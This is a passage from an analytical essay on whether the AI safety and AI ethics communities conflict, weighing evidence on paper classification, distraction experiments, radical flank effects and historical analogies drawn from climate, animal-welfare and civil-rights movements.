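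A small example shows how two fields can have few ties even if everyone in them gets along. Suppose that each field has 100 researchers. In each, 90 people work on subjects that only their own field studies, and ten work on a subject that both fields share. Everyone chooses one co-author at random from the people who work on the same kind of subject. Only the 20 people on the shared subject can choose someone from the other field, and for each of them ten of the 19 possible partners belong to it. The proportion of choices that cross between the fields is

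20/200 × 10/19 ≈ 5 percent.

So 95 percent of collaboration stays within a field, even though nobody has avoided anyone. Detecting avoidance would require looking only at the shared subject, where about 53 percent of choices should cross fields. If only 10 percent did, dislike would be a plausible explanation, but so would separate conferences and separate employers.

### How a language model scored the papers

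The finding by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh that 95.4 percent of AI papers are disengaged from the other field needs the same caution. They assembled 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, many of them from research labs. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4:

1. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. A paper that never mentions the other field gets 1, and a paper mainly about those positions gets 4.
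2. The integration score measures how far a paper combines the concerns of both fields. A paper that stays within its own field gets 1, and so does one that treats the other field only as an opponent. A paper that builds a joint method or proposal gets 4.

Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and 3 and 4 as high, which gives four categories. The researchers left out 19 papers because they could not get the full text.

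| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Coexistence: 72 papers |
| High engagement | Confrontation: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |

To check the model, the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that it had first placed outside disengagement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, the researchers then read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised the values to 0.68 and 0.62. These later values are less reassuring because the researchers' revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

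Scoring mistakes could considerably change the sizes of the three small categories, but not the finding that most papers are disengaged. The researchers checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If 2 percent of all the papers classified that way belonged in the other three categories, those categories would gain about 67 papers, but more than 93 percent of all papers would still be disengaged.

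The bigger problem is the word "disengagement", which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields. A paper can get a low score without any such refusal. About 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field, but someone who writes about protecting an image classifier from doctored photographs may have had no reason to mention it. This kind of robustness is the subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers and none of the bridging or confrontational ones.

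The two fields engage with each other mostly on questions of values. About three in ten bridging papers and three in ten confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with only a tenth of disengaged papers. A shared subject therefore gives people something to argue about as well as to work on together, as carbon trading and "loss and damage" did for climate groups.

Confrontation is rare in both fields but more common in AI ethics, with 26 confrontational papers compared with 6 in AI safety. This supports Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back come from AI ethics, and it draws on a broader set of papers than his own reading. AI safety papers were more likely to attempt bridging, by 38 to 21. But an author can also show contempt for the other field by citing no one in it, and such a paper would count as disengaged.

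### Missing data on the people in AI

Neither team counted its authors by race, sex or class, and there seem to be no reliable figures covering both AI communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that scholars have begun to study the people in AI safety, but that there is little comparable work on AI ethics. They also left funding out of their study, though they think it may be among the main causes of open confrontation.

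Counting only AI safety researchers would not show whether demographics explain the field's divide from AI ethics. Suppose 75 percent of them were men, as critics of the field's narrow membership might expect. If the same were true of all machine-learning researchers, AI safety would be no more male than the profession it recruits from. Sex could not explain the divide if AI ethics had the same proportion of men. Even if AI ethics had a much smaller share, the difference might come from the disciplines each field recruits from, such as computer science and sociology. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask people in both communities about their background, training and employer, and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

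## Experiments on whether one concern weakens another

Climate campaigners who avoided talking about adaptation, animal rights abolitionists who oppose welfare reforms, and AI ethics researchers who object to talk of extinction have all claimed that attention to the other side's concern weakens support for their own. Researchers can test part of this claim by randomly assigning some people to read about one concern and then asking them about the other.

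What the experiment measures depends on what the comparison group reads. If they read nothing or something unrelated, it measures the effect of adding a message to what people already hear. If they read about the rival concern, it measures the effect of replacing one message with the other. Activists often fear replacement because newspapers have limited space.

### Adaptation and support for emissions cuts

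According to *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, news about adaptation might reduce support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem manageable and cuts less necessary, or it might increase support by alarming people about the cost of adapting.

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. Depending on the group, the article described the technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or reduce vulnerability to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates in the other groups, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not replicate this result. The researchers found no evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for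 emissions cuts or concern about the climate.

Evans and colleagues found a more encouraging result in 2014. People who first answered questions about adapting to local sea-level rise were then more willing to cut their own emissions, for example by flying less. But in a British experiment that summer, 800 people read about either adaptation or emissions cuts, and on average the two texts led to similar support for cuts. People who began with little concern about the climate supported cuts more after reading about adaptation, while those who were already worried supported them more after reading about cuts. These differences were small, but if they are real, a campaigner who talks about adaptation could lose a little support among her followers and gain some among people who had been ignoring her.

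Jia, Tian and Liu (2021), in *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, came closer to Gore's original view. They concluded from experiments with 1,500 students in Chongqing, China, that news of green technology makes people less worried about the climate. In the first experiment, 600 students rated climate risks, read about new technologies and rated the risks again. The average score fell by 2.23 points among students who read that the technology would help people adapt, 2.79 among those who read that it would reduce emissions, and 2.42 among those whose article did not mention the climate. The type of article made no significant difference overall. Because every student read about a technology, the experiment can't show whether the technology reassured them or they simply answered differently the second time.

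Surveys also suggest that the two concerns go together. In two European samples, of 616 and 309 people, *Hand in Hand* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2015) found that those willing to reduce emissions were usually also willing to prepare for climate change. This is only a correlation, and people who worry about the climate would probably favour both even if news about one slightly reduced their interest in the other.

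Survey respondents can support both policies without giving anything up. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) gave 2,182 Germans ten euros each to divide between emissions cuts and adaptation in Germany, so giving more to one meant giving less to the other. Participants first read about climate risks, either in Germany in the near future or worldwide in the long term. Greater worry about near-term risks at home led participants to give more to adaptation, while greater worry about long-term global risks led them to give more to emissions cuts.

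So attention can move money from one concern to another. But Heckenhahn and colleagues fixed the total at ten euros, so one cause could gain only if the other lost. Their result shows how people divide a fixed budget, but real climate budgets can grow. Participants also read about risks, not adaptation policies, so the experiment did not directly test the fear that talk of sea walls weakens support for emissions cuts.

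A natural experiment in California tested the effect of experiencing adaptation rather than reading about it. In 2019, power companies cut off electricity in some areas to keep their lines from starting wildfires. Mildenberger, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of public safety power shut-offs on climate change attitudes*, compared residents of these areas with similar people who had kept their power. The outages did not change people's views on climate policy, but they made people more inclined to buy fossil-fuel generators. Adaptation can therefore raise emissions by changing what people buy.

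Gore's fear has little support as a claim about public opinion, because the best evidence for it comes from an experiment in which people could give money to one policy only by taking it from the other.

### News of cage-free reforms

Francione expects news of welfare reforms to make people more comfortable with eating animals. *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (2022) describes a test of this with 1,520 American adults. Each person read a short article about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, the use of battery cages, or traffic jams. The researchers then measured opposition to animal farming with five questions, such as whether participants would support a ban on slaughterhouses or join a demonstration against factory farming. They also asked about support for further reforms. The table shows how far the averages of the first two groups were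 above the traffic group's, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Cage-free article | Battery-cage article |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to animal farming | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Support for further reforms | 0.19 | 0.25 |

These effects are small. Researchers often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation.

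The cage-free article's effect on opposition to farming had a d of 0.10. By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 54 percent of the people who read the cage-free article were more opposed to farming than the average reader of the traffic article, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect.

The experiment's result was not statistically significant, but it is still useful evidence against complacency. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 0.07-point fall in opposition to farming to a 0.35-point rise. A single article about reforms is therefore unlikely to reduce opposition by more than a trivial amount.

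Abolitionists have slightly more reason to worry about news of reforms replacing descriptions of cages. Opposition was 0.10 points lower among people who read about reforms than among those who read about cages, with an interval from −0.30 to +0.11. The result is compatible with no difference, but also with a small loss of opposition whenever a charity sends its supporters good news about cage-free eggs instead of a description of battery cages.

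The researchers also tested Francione's explanation. If he were right, people who read about reforms should have become more likely to think that farmed animals are treated well. They were less likely to think so than people who read about traffic, perhaps because an article about taking hens out of cages reminds readers that hens live in cages. Compared with the article on cages, news of reforms seemed to strengthen the belief that animals are there to serve human needs, but this effect was tiny and could be due to chance.

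Francione's main complaint, though, is about charities that praise companies and companies that use the praise to sell meat. Paying people £0.75 to read a neutral article at home is a poor test of how they respond to a reassuring label in a shop. Data from real shops are ambiguous. *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* describes a study by the economist Jayson Lusk of supermarket sales in San Francisco and Oakland around the time of Proposition 2, California's 2008 ballot measure on cages. He found that news coverage probably increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced it for other kinds. A reformer would call that progress, but Francione could answer that these shoppers were still buying eggs.

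Bruers (2023), in *Animal welfare certified meat is not a stepping stone to meat reduction*, took a position closer to Francione's. He concluded from a survey that promoting certified meat could lead to somewhat better animal farming in the long run but not to its end. He noted that his work had not been peer reviewed. Answering the question requires evidence that covers years, because people could welcome the next reform and still never stop buying eggs.

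### Stories about extinction from AI

The best test of the distraction argument about AI is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

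The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

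As intended, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was mixed. The table's earlier results for capability are from February, and those for likelihood and impact are from May.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
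| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. The values in the table are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would make about three of them look true by chance.

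The clearest change was a rise in February, when stories about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing present harms too. The fall of 0.42 points in the impact rating is the one result that favours the distraction argument, and it barely missed the usual threshold. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value for June was 0.45, which implies a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely. A simple average of the two estimates is

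(−0.42 + 0.11) / 2 ≈ −0.16

on a ten-point scale. Even a real fall would be hard to interpret. Someone who has just read about human extinction may give a biased hiring program a lower score by comparison, without caring any less about it.

People in all groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her statement is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentator goes further than Hoes and calls the distraction claim "simply" not true. He also objects that Hoes called extinction risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study. If anything, that phrase makes the result more credible, since it suggests she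 did not want to defend people who worry about extinction.

There seems to be no direct replication yet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts the result as evidence that one concern does not distract individuals from another. But it adds that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

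Grunewald's data from 2023 cover some of these outcomes, but they are observational, so they are weaker evidence about causes. He estimated that when web searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about the Algorithmic Justice League, an AI ethics group, rose by 0.3. For most other topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Several prominent AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during or after that spring's publicity about extinction. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year, compared with $114,000 a year under a five-year grant from 2021. Grunewald cautioned that none of this was conclusive. His model of web searches probably left out other causes, and grants can take months to arrange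 and longer to reflect a change in mood. ChatGPT had also increased interest in AI generally, so AI ethics could have gained attention but still less than it would have without the talk of extinction.

### What would show that one concern crowds out another

Most of these experiments measured ordinary people's opinions minutes after they read something, whereas activists worry about legislators' time, donors' money and how priorities are set over years. People can raise their ratings of two dangers at once, but legislators' time is limited. If a parliamentary committee has time for 20 hearings a year and gives four to extinction, 16 are left for everything else, even if every voter is as worried about biased software as before.

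The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 shows how concern about existential risk might crowd out AI ethics. Three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, though he thought an international meeting had good reason to choose inherently global dangers. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Whether the summit set back AI ethics depends on whether governments then did that work.

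Survey experiments could miss an effect on institutions in other ways. A change too small to detect after one article might grow over hundreds, or it might fade within a day. A few foundation officers can also redirect a large share of a small field's money without any change in public opinion.

But showing that AI ethics lost attention would not prove the distraction argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues say critics have to show that hype or investment, for example, increased, that talk of existential risk caused the increase, and that the increase then distracted from present harms. They think a simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted it, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

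An experiment that tested the activists' fear more directly would ask donors or legislative staff to divide something scarce, but also let them increase the total. Suppose donors with $100 each normally keep $40, give $30 for work on bias and give $30 for work on extinction. After reading about extinction, they might keep only $20 and give the extra $20 for work on extinction, so work on bias would still get $30. If they still kept $40 but moved $10 from bias to extinction, concern about extinction would be crowding out work on bias.

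Records of real decisions would be more convincing still. The fear would gain strong support if foundations that took up extinction risk in 2023 then cut their grants for work on bias, while similar foundations that ignored extinction did not. Researchers could also compare legislative committees by counting their hearings on bias before and after members became interested in extinction. The comparison would have to cover several years, because a foundation that changed its priorities in 2023 might still be paying grants it had promised in 2021.

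## Radical flanks and whether splits help or hurt reform

Movements divide in different ways, and studies of whether division does harm often mix them up. A radical flank is a group that shares a movement's cause but has more extreme tactics or demands than the rest, such as climate protesters who block motorways. A factional split divides a single organisation. Groups with separate origins can also work on different subjects, as health security experts and global health advocates do in pandemic policy. Each kind of division could help or harm reform for different reasons, so findings about radical flanks may not apply to factional splits.

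### Contrast and association

The sociologist Herbert Haines popularized the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s. The effect is positive if radicals increase support for moderates in the same movement, and negative if they reduce it. Support can mean public approval, donations or government concessions.

Radical activists could help moderates by contrast, since someone who finds a climate march unreasonable may think better of it after seeing other activists smash windows. They could also hurt moderates if people blame the moderates for what the radicals did. Waging Nonviolence (2022) suggests an example from Britain, where Extinction Rebellion disrupted a station in a mostly working-class area at rush hour. This may have made climate activists in general look privileged and middle-class, whether or not they were.

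A radical protest can win the moderates some supporters and lose them others at the same time. If 30 people in 100 warm to the moderates after a blockade and 25 turn against them, a poll shows a gain of only five points, although more than half of the public has changed its mind.

### Donations to the civil rights movement

Haines tested the idea on the American civil rights movement by tracing how much outside funding its organisations received, including from churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's 1988 book, lists the seven organisations he studied. The National Urban League was the most moderate, followed by the NAACP. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) were at the radical end.

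The moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply during the 1960s. After 1965 the income of CORE and SNCC generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income.

The moderates' incomes diverged from those of CORE and SNCC at about the time CORE and SNCC were turning to Black Power, as we would expect if the contrast with radicals made moderates more appealing to donors. This helps to rule out two simpler explanations. If riots and radical speeches had turned white donors against the whole cause, the moderates should have lost money too. If donors had just become more generous towards civil rights, CORE and SNCC should have kept gaining.

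But the dates also limit the claim, because SNCC was founded in 1960 and so can't explain why the moderates' income began to rise in 1957. After 1965, some donors may have moved their gifts from SNCC to the Urban League without liking the League any more than before. Haines also counted government money, so moderate groups could have gained income for running new anti-poverty programmes. Finally, 46 percent of his income figures were estimated or missing.

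Haines also argued that fear of radicals led officials to grant the moderates' older demands, such as integrated schools and protection for Black voters. Morgan names the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers as examples of these radicals, and the laws she lists date from 1964 and 1965. The Panthers formed in October 1966, so they can't have influenced these laws, though riots and other militant groups might have.

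### Experiments with invented activist groups

Experiments can avoid the problem of timing because researchers decide who reads about the radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two such experiments with 2,772 people. Each person read about one activist group, whose tactics and demands varied between participants, and then read the same description of a moderate group.

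In the first experiment, some participants read about farm animal activists who marched peacefully, and others read about activists who threw blood and entrails on streets and meat trucks. The activists wanted either better farms or an end to all use of animals for food. In the second experiment, climate activists either marched peacefully or threw stones at oil company employees' cars, and wanted to phase out fossil fuels within either 15 years or one year.

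Extreme tactics increased support for the moderate group in both experiments. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 points in the first and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, which used a different scale. Both effects are small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.14. Participants who read about extreme tactics also thought the moderates' own tactics were less radical, as the contrast explanation predicts.

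Extreme demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they demand.

| Movement and the first group's demands | Support for moderates after peaceful tactics | Support for moderates after extreme tactics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, moderate demands | 4.90 | 5.32 | 0.42 |
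| Animals, radical demands | 5.12 | 5.17 | 0.05 |
| Climate, moderate demands | 68.4 | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| Climate, radical demands | 70.2 | 72.8 | 2.6 |

In both experiments, moderates gained less from extreme tactics when the activists using them also had radical demands. These differences were not statistically significant, so they may be due to chance. But real radicals often combine extreme tactics with radical demands, so the overall averages could overstate how much they help moderates.

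In the animal experiment, extreme tactics reduced support for the radical group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times the 0.24 points the moderates gained. Whether this helps a movement depends on which group contributes more to reform. If the moderates negotiate the laws and the radicals have no other role, the movement may benefit overall.

Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues admit makes contrast more likely. In real life, people may hear about the groups months apart, and opponents may insist that the groups are the same. The descriptions also mentioned no ties to the radicals that the moderates would have had to explain.

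*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports another pair of experiments, which produced a larger effect. In one, participants read about students protesting against their university's decision to serve less sustainable food. Support for a peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when a second group had used violence (d = 0.50). *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated this test with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (d = 0.03).

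Kane's replication is small (127 people) and self-published, but its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly −0.3 to 0.4, excludes the original effect of 0.50. It does not exclude the 0.14 in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, an effect that would take about 1,600 people to detect reliably. Kane's sample also had smaller shares of women and conservatives than the original, which may partly explain the different results.

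### A week of motorway protests

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil, which wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, spent five days blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research organisation that knew the dates in advance, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people before the protests and 1,415 of the same people afterwards. Ostarek and colleagues published the study in Nature Sustainability (2024).

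Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the survey, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey tests the effect of real protest better than a story about an invented group does, but everyone surveyed lived through the same week of protests, so there was no comparison group.

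The UN climate conference COP27 took place at the same time. The researchers thought it might explain the general rise in support but not the link between support and awareness of Just Stop Oil, since people who became more aware of the group did not become more supportive of climate policy. This makes COP27 a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight could have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth.

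Even if the protests caused the connection, they would explain only part of the change. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each additional point went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. If both figures use the survey's own scales, the protests account for

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

of a total rise of 0.06, or about a third. Awareness of Just Stop Oil also had a slightly negative relationship with support for climate policy, though it could easily be due to chance. So Friends of the Earth may have gained supporters without its policies gaining any.

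### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies give moderates less reason to welcome radicals. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examined the group's campaign from 2022 to 2025 and found that it had no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or oil licences. Only 16 percent of the public viewed the group favourably. In a separate survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of it, but only 17 people could describe its demand accurately. The paper concluded that "the jury is still out" on whether the group had helped or harmed the wider climate movement.

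The campaign also shows how opponents can associate a party with radical protesters. In 2023 the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party, which opposed new licences, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Public opinion turned against a ban on licences that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, and had turned back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues thought the government's arguments, especially about depending less on Russian energy, were a more likely cause than the protests. But ministers had used the protesters to make their case. There was no opposition of this kind in the experiments with invented groups.

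Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants who read about activists blockading and spray-painting property thought less of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that this reduced support for the wider movement. By contrast, the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six earlier experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with the causes themselves. Feinberg and Willer, who co-wrote the 2022 study, also worked on those experiments.

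The most detailed recent study comes from Germany, where Last Generation blocked roads and the more moderate Fridays for Future held authorised marches. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments by their attitude to Fridays for Future. Attitudes could have changed without any radicals, so they compared what followed news about Last Generation with what followed news about Fridays for Future itself.

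In the short term, news about the radical group, Last Generation, widened the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets' readers in their views of Fridays for Future. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7 percent at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5 percent at right-leaning ones. Ten articles about Fridays for Future had the opposite effect, lowering the odds by 10 percent on the left and raising them by 4 percent on the right.

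In news articles, journalists became less favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future when it had been in the news a lot, but not when the radical Last Generation had been. Mayrhofer and colleagues count this difference as a positive flank effect, meaning that the radicals helped the moderates, though it seems to reflect fatigue with the moderates more than any new sympathy for them.

The benefits did not last. Over the whole period, 100 additional articles about Fridays for Future were associated with 14 percent higher odds of a more favourable comment at left-leaning outlets, compared with only 7 percent for Last Generation. People who write comments are unusually engaged, and other political events could have influenced them, so these percentages do not describe the German public. But they suggest that an experiment lasting a few minutes may measure the moderates' gain when it is largest.

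A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radical flanks can help or hurt a movement. They thought harm was more likely when radicals used violence. Simpson and colleagues found a benefit even when activists threw stones and bottles at cars, but their participants read about an imaginary attack and may have been more forgiving than people who see a real one on the news.

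### Gamson's 53 groups

Opinion studies measure support, but reformers usually want changes in law or policy. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson compared 53 American groups that challenged an authority, such as an employer or the government, between 1800 and 1945. One of his measures of success was whether a group won new advantages for the people it represented. About 70 percent of the groups without a factional split did so, compared with about 22 percent of those that split.

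| | Won new advantages | Did not | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that split | 5 | 18 | 23 | 22 percent |
| Groups that did not split | 21 | 9 | 30 | 70 percent |

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 48 percentage points, even with so few groups. But the figures are equally consistent with splits causing failure and with failure causing splits. Of the 27 groups that failed, 18 split (67 percent), compared with 5 of the 26 that succeeded (19 percent). Members of a losing group have good reason to quarrel about what went wrong, and less reason to stay.

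Dates could separate these explanations. Suppose that 12 of the 18 failed groups had split only after they were clearly beaten. These 12 were still united when they lost, so they belong in the other row. Then 11 groups had split before the outcome, and 5 of them succeeded:

5 / 11 ≈ 45 percent.

The other 42 groups were united at the time, and 21 of them (50 percent) succeeded. The gap has almost disappeared, although no group's history has changed. The number 12 is invented, but the example shows that we can't use a table without dates to measure how much harm splits do.

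A third possibility is that something else causes both splits and failure. Groups that want to remove their opponents from power, as revolutionary parties do, rarely succeed and may also quarrel more. In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof reanalysed Gamson's data in the American Journal of Sociology and found that factional splits and the aim of displacing opponents were both still important predictors of failure when they considered several group characteristics together. This makes it less likely that the groups' aims explain the whole gap, but adjusting for aims can't show whether the split or the defeat came first.

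A movement can grow even as it splits, as American labour did. Union membership rose from under 4 million in 1935 to over 14 million in 1945, and the CIO unions broke with the American Federation of Labor during that decade. The two federations competed for members, and the breakaway unions organised factory workers whom many craft unions had neglected. A new law protecting unions and the wartime demand for workers probably contributed more to this growth than the split did, so the growth may show only that the split did less damage than its critics feared.

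### When failure creates radicals

Defeat can produce radicals as well as splits. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, a theoretical study of protest (2024), describes a population in which most people have stopped protesting but are prepared to use radical methods. A researcher who looked only at the end of a failed campaign would find radicals there and might conclude that they caused the failure.

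Simpson and colleagues point out that a small group may turn to extreme tactics as a last resort when a moderate rival is winning all the attention. The moderates would then seem to benefit from radicals who appeared because the moderates were already doing well. This could also explain Haines's income figures, since the moderates had begun to gain money before the most radical groups emerged.

In a 2015 article in the journal Mobilization, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock looked for a flank effect in a much larger set of conflicts, 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Having an armed group fighting for the same cause did not improve a campaign's chances. It was associated with lower public participation, which was in turn associated with a lower chance of success.

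They suggested that armed groups frighten ordinary people away from protests. A brutal government could also explain part of the pattern, by keeping some people at home and driving others to take up arms. Either way, the study doesn't support the idea that violence by a few helps the peaceful majority. It is weaker evidence about campaigns for ordinary reforms in democracies, where blocking a road is more common than armed revolt.

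### Which AI camp would be the flank

AI safety and AI ethics began separately and mostly study different harms, so they resemble groups with different subjects more than a radical flank and its moderates. They are also not halves of an organisation that split. Gamson's table is therefore weak evidence about whether their quarrel will make AI regulation fail.

People could also disagree about which camp is more radical. A minister might choose AI safety, because some of its members want to stop companies from training the most powerful systems. An executive might choose AI ethics, because many of its members object to how the industry treats workers and gathers data, and would not be satisfied with safer versions of the same products. The camps differ here in their demands, which had little effect in the experiments. Researchers in both camps mostly write papers, sign letters and advise officials,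 so neither uses the radical tactics that made another group look moderate in those experiments.

AI safety has a clearer radical flank within it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat attributed to a member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and another campaign group, PauseAI, condemned violence. Other activists have gone on hunger strike outside AI companies. The writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would link reasonable AI safety organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers, who worked on the Just Stop Oil survey, told Transformer that radicals can either raise interest in a subject or leave the whole movement "tarnished".

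An attack motivated by fear of superintelligence would hurt AI ethics mainly if the public saw AI safety and AI ethics as one movement. Most people probably know little about the difference, and opponents of regulation would have a reason to blur it, much as Conservative ministers linked Labour to Just Stop Oil.

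## How far the comparison carries to AI

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. The similarities were real, but he had no reason to think that a moon produces life. People who compare AI safety and AI ethics with older movements can make the same mistake by counting similarities without asking which ones mattered.

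### What makes an analogy strong

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for a good argument from analogy, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013):

1. In the familiar case, there is a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome.
2. The same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference rules it out.

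In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's 2010 book, Easwaran explains that an analogy makes a conclusion plausible if the two cases share at least one critical feature and are not known to differ in any critical feature. Other similarities and differences only make the analogy somewhat stronger or weaker. Water and an atmosphere are critical for life, so Reid's argument for life on Mars looked worse when astronomers found that the planet lacked them, and better when later evidence suggested that it once had both. Even a good analogy shows only that an idea deserves investigation.

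Conservation and environmental justice groups published a joint programme in 2019, and the AI camps might be able to do the same. The most visible similarity between the two cases is the complaint that a mostly white, well-funded group sets the agenda. That complaint helps to explain why the environmental groups quarrelled, but their programme owed more to a coming election and some shared policy aims. The groups also all believed that climate change was real and dangerous. If the programme depended on that belief, the analogy is weak, because the AI camps have no comparable agreement about the danger.

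Politicians often choose analogies badly. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) uses interviews with officials and declassified documents to show how comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu shaped American decisions in Vietnam. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) recounts that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself that giving in would be "another Munich", though a friend in the Senate repeatedly told him it would not. *"Afghanistanization;" the Obama Administration's Use of the Vietnam Analogy* (Hornstein, 2021) quotes Khong's explanation that leaders pick cases for their "superficial similarities", and adds that they favour events they remember vividly.

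An analogy can be useful even when the cases differ a great deal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that critics often reject policies modelled on nuclear treaties because they consider AI too different from nuclear technology. It argues that an analogy must be closer to justify copying a policy than to serve other purposes. An older movement can suggest what to look for in AI even if nobody should copy what it did.

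### The cases compared

| Case | Origins | Lines of division | Substance | Ending by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental justice and conservation | Separate | Race, class, money | What counts as environmental; carbon trading | Shared demands since 2019 |
| Mitigation and adaptation | One field of climate policy | Nationality and wealth, but not among writers in rich countries | Whether adaptation weakens emissions cuts | Shared demands among advocates; near absorption by governments |
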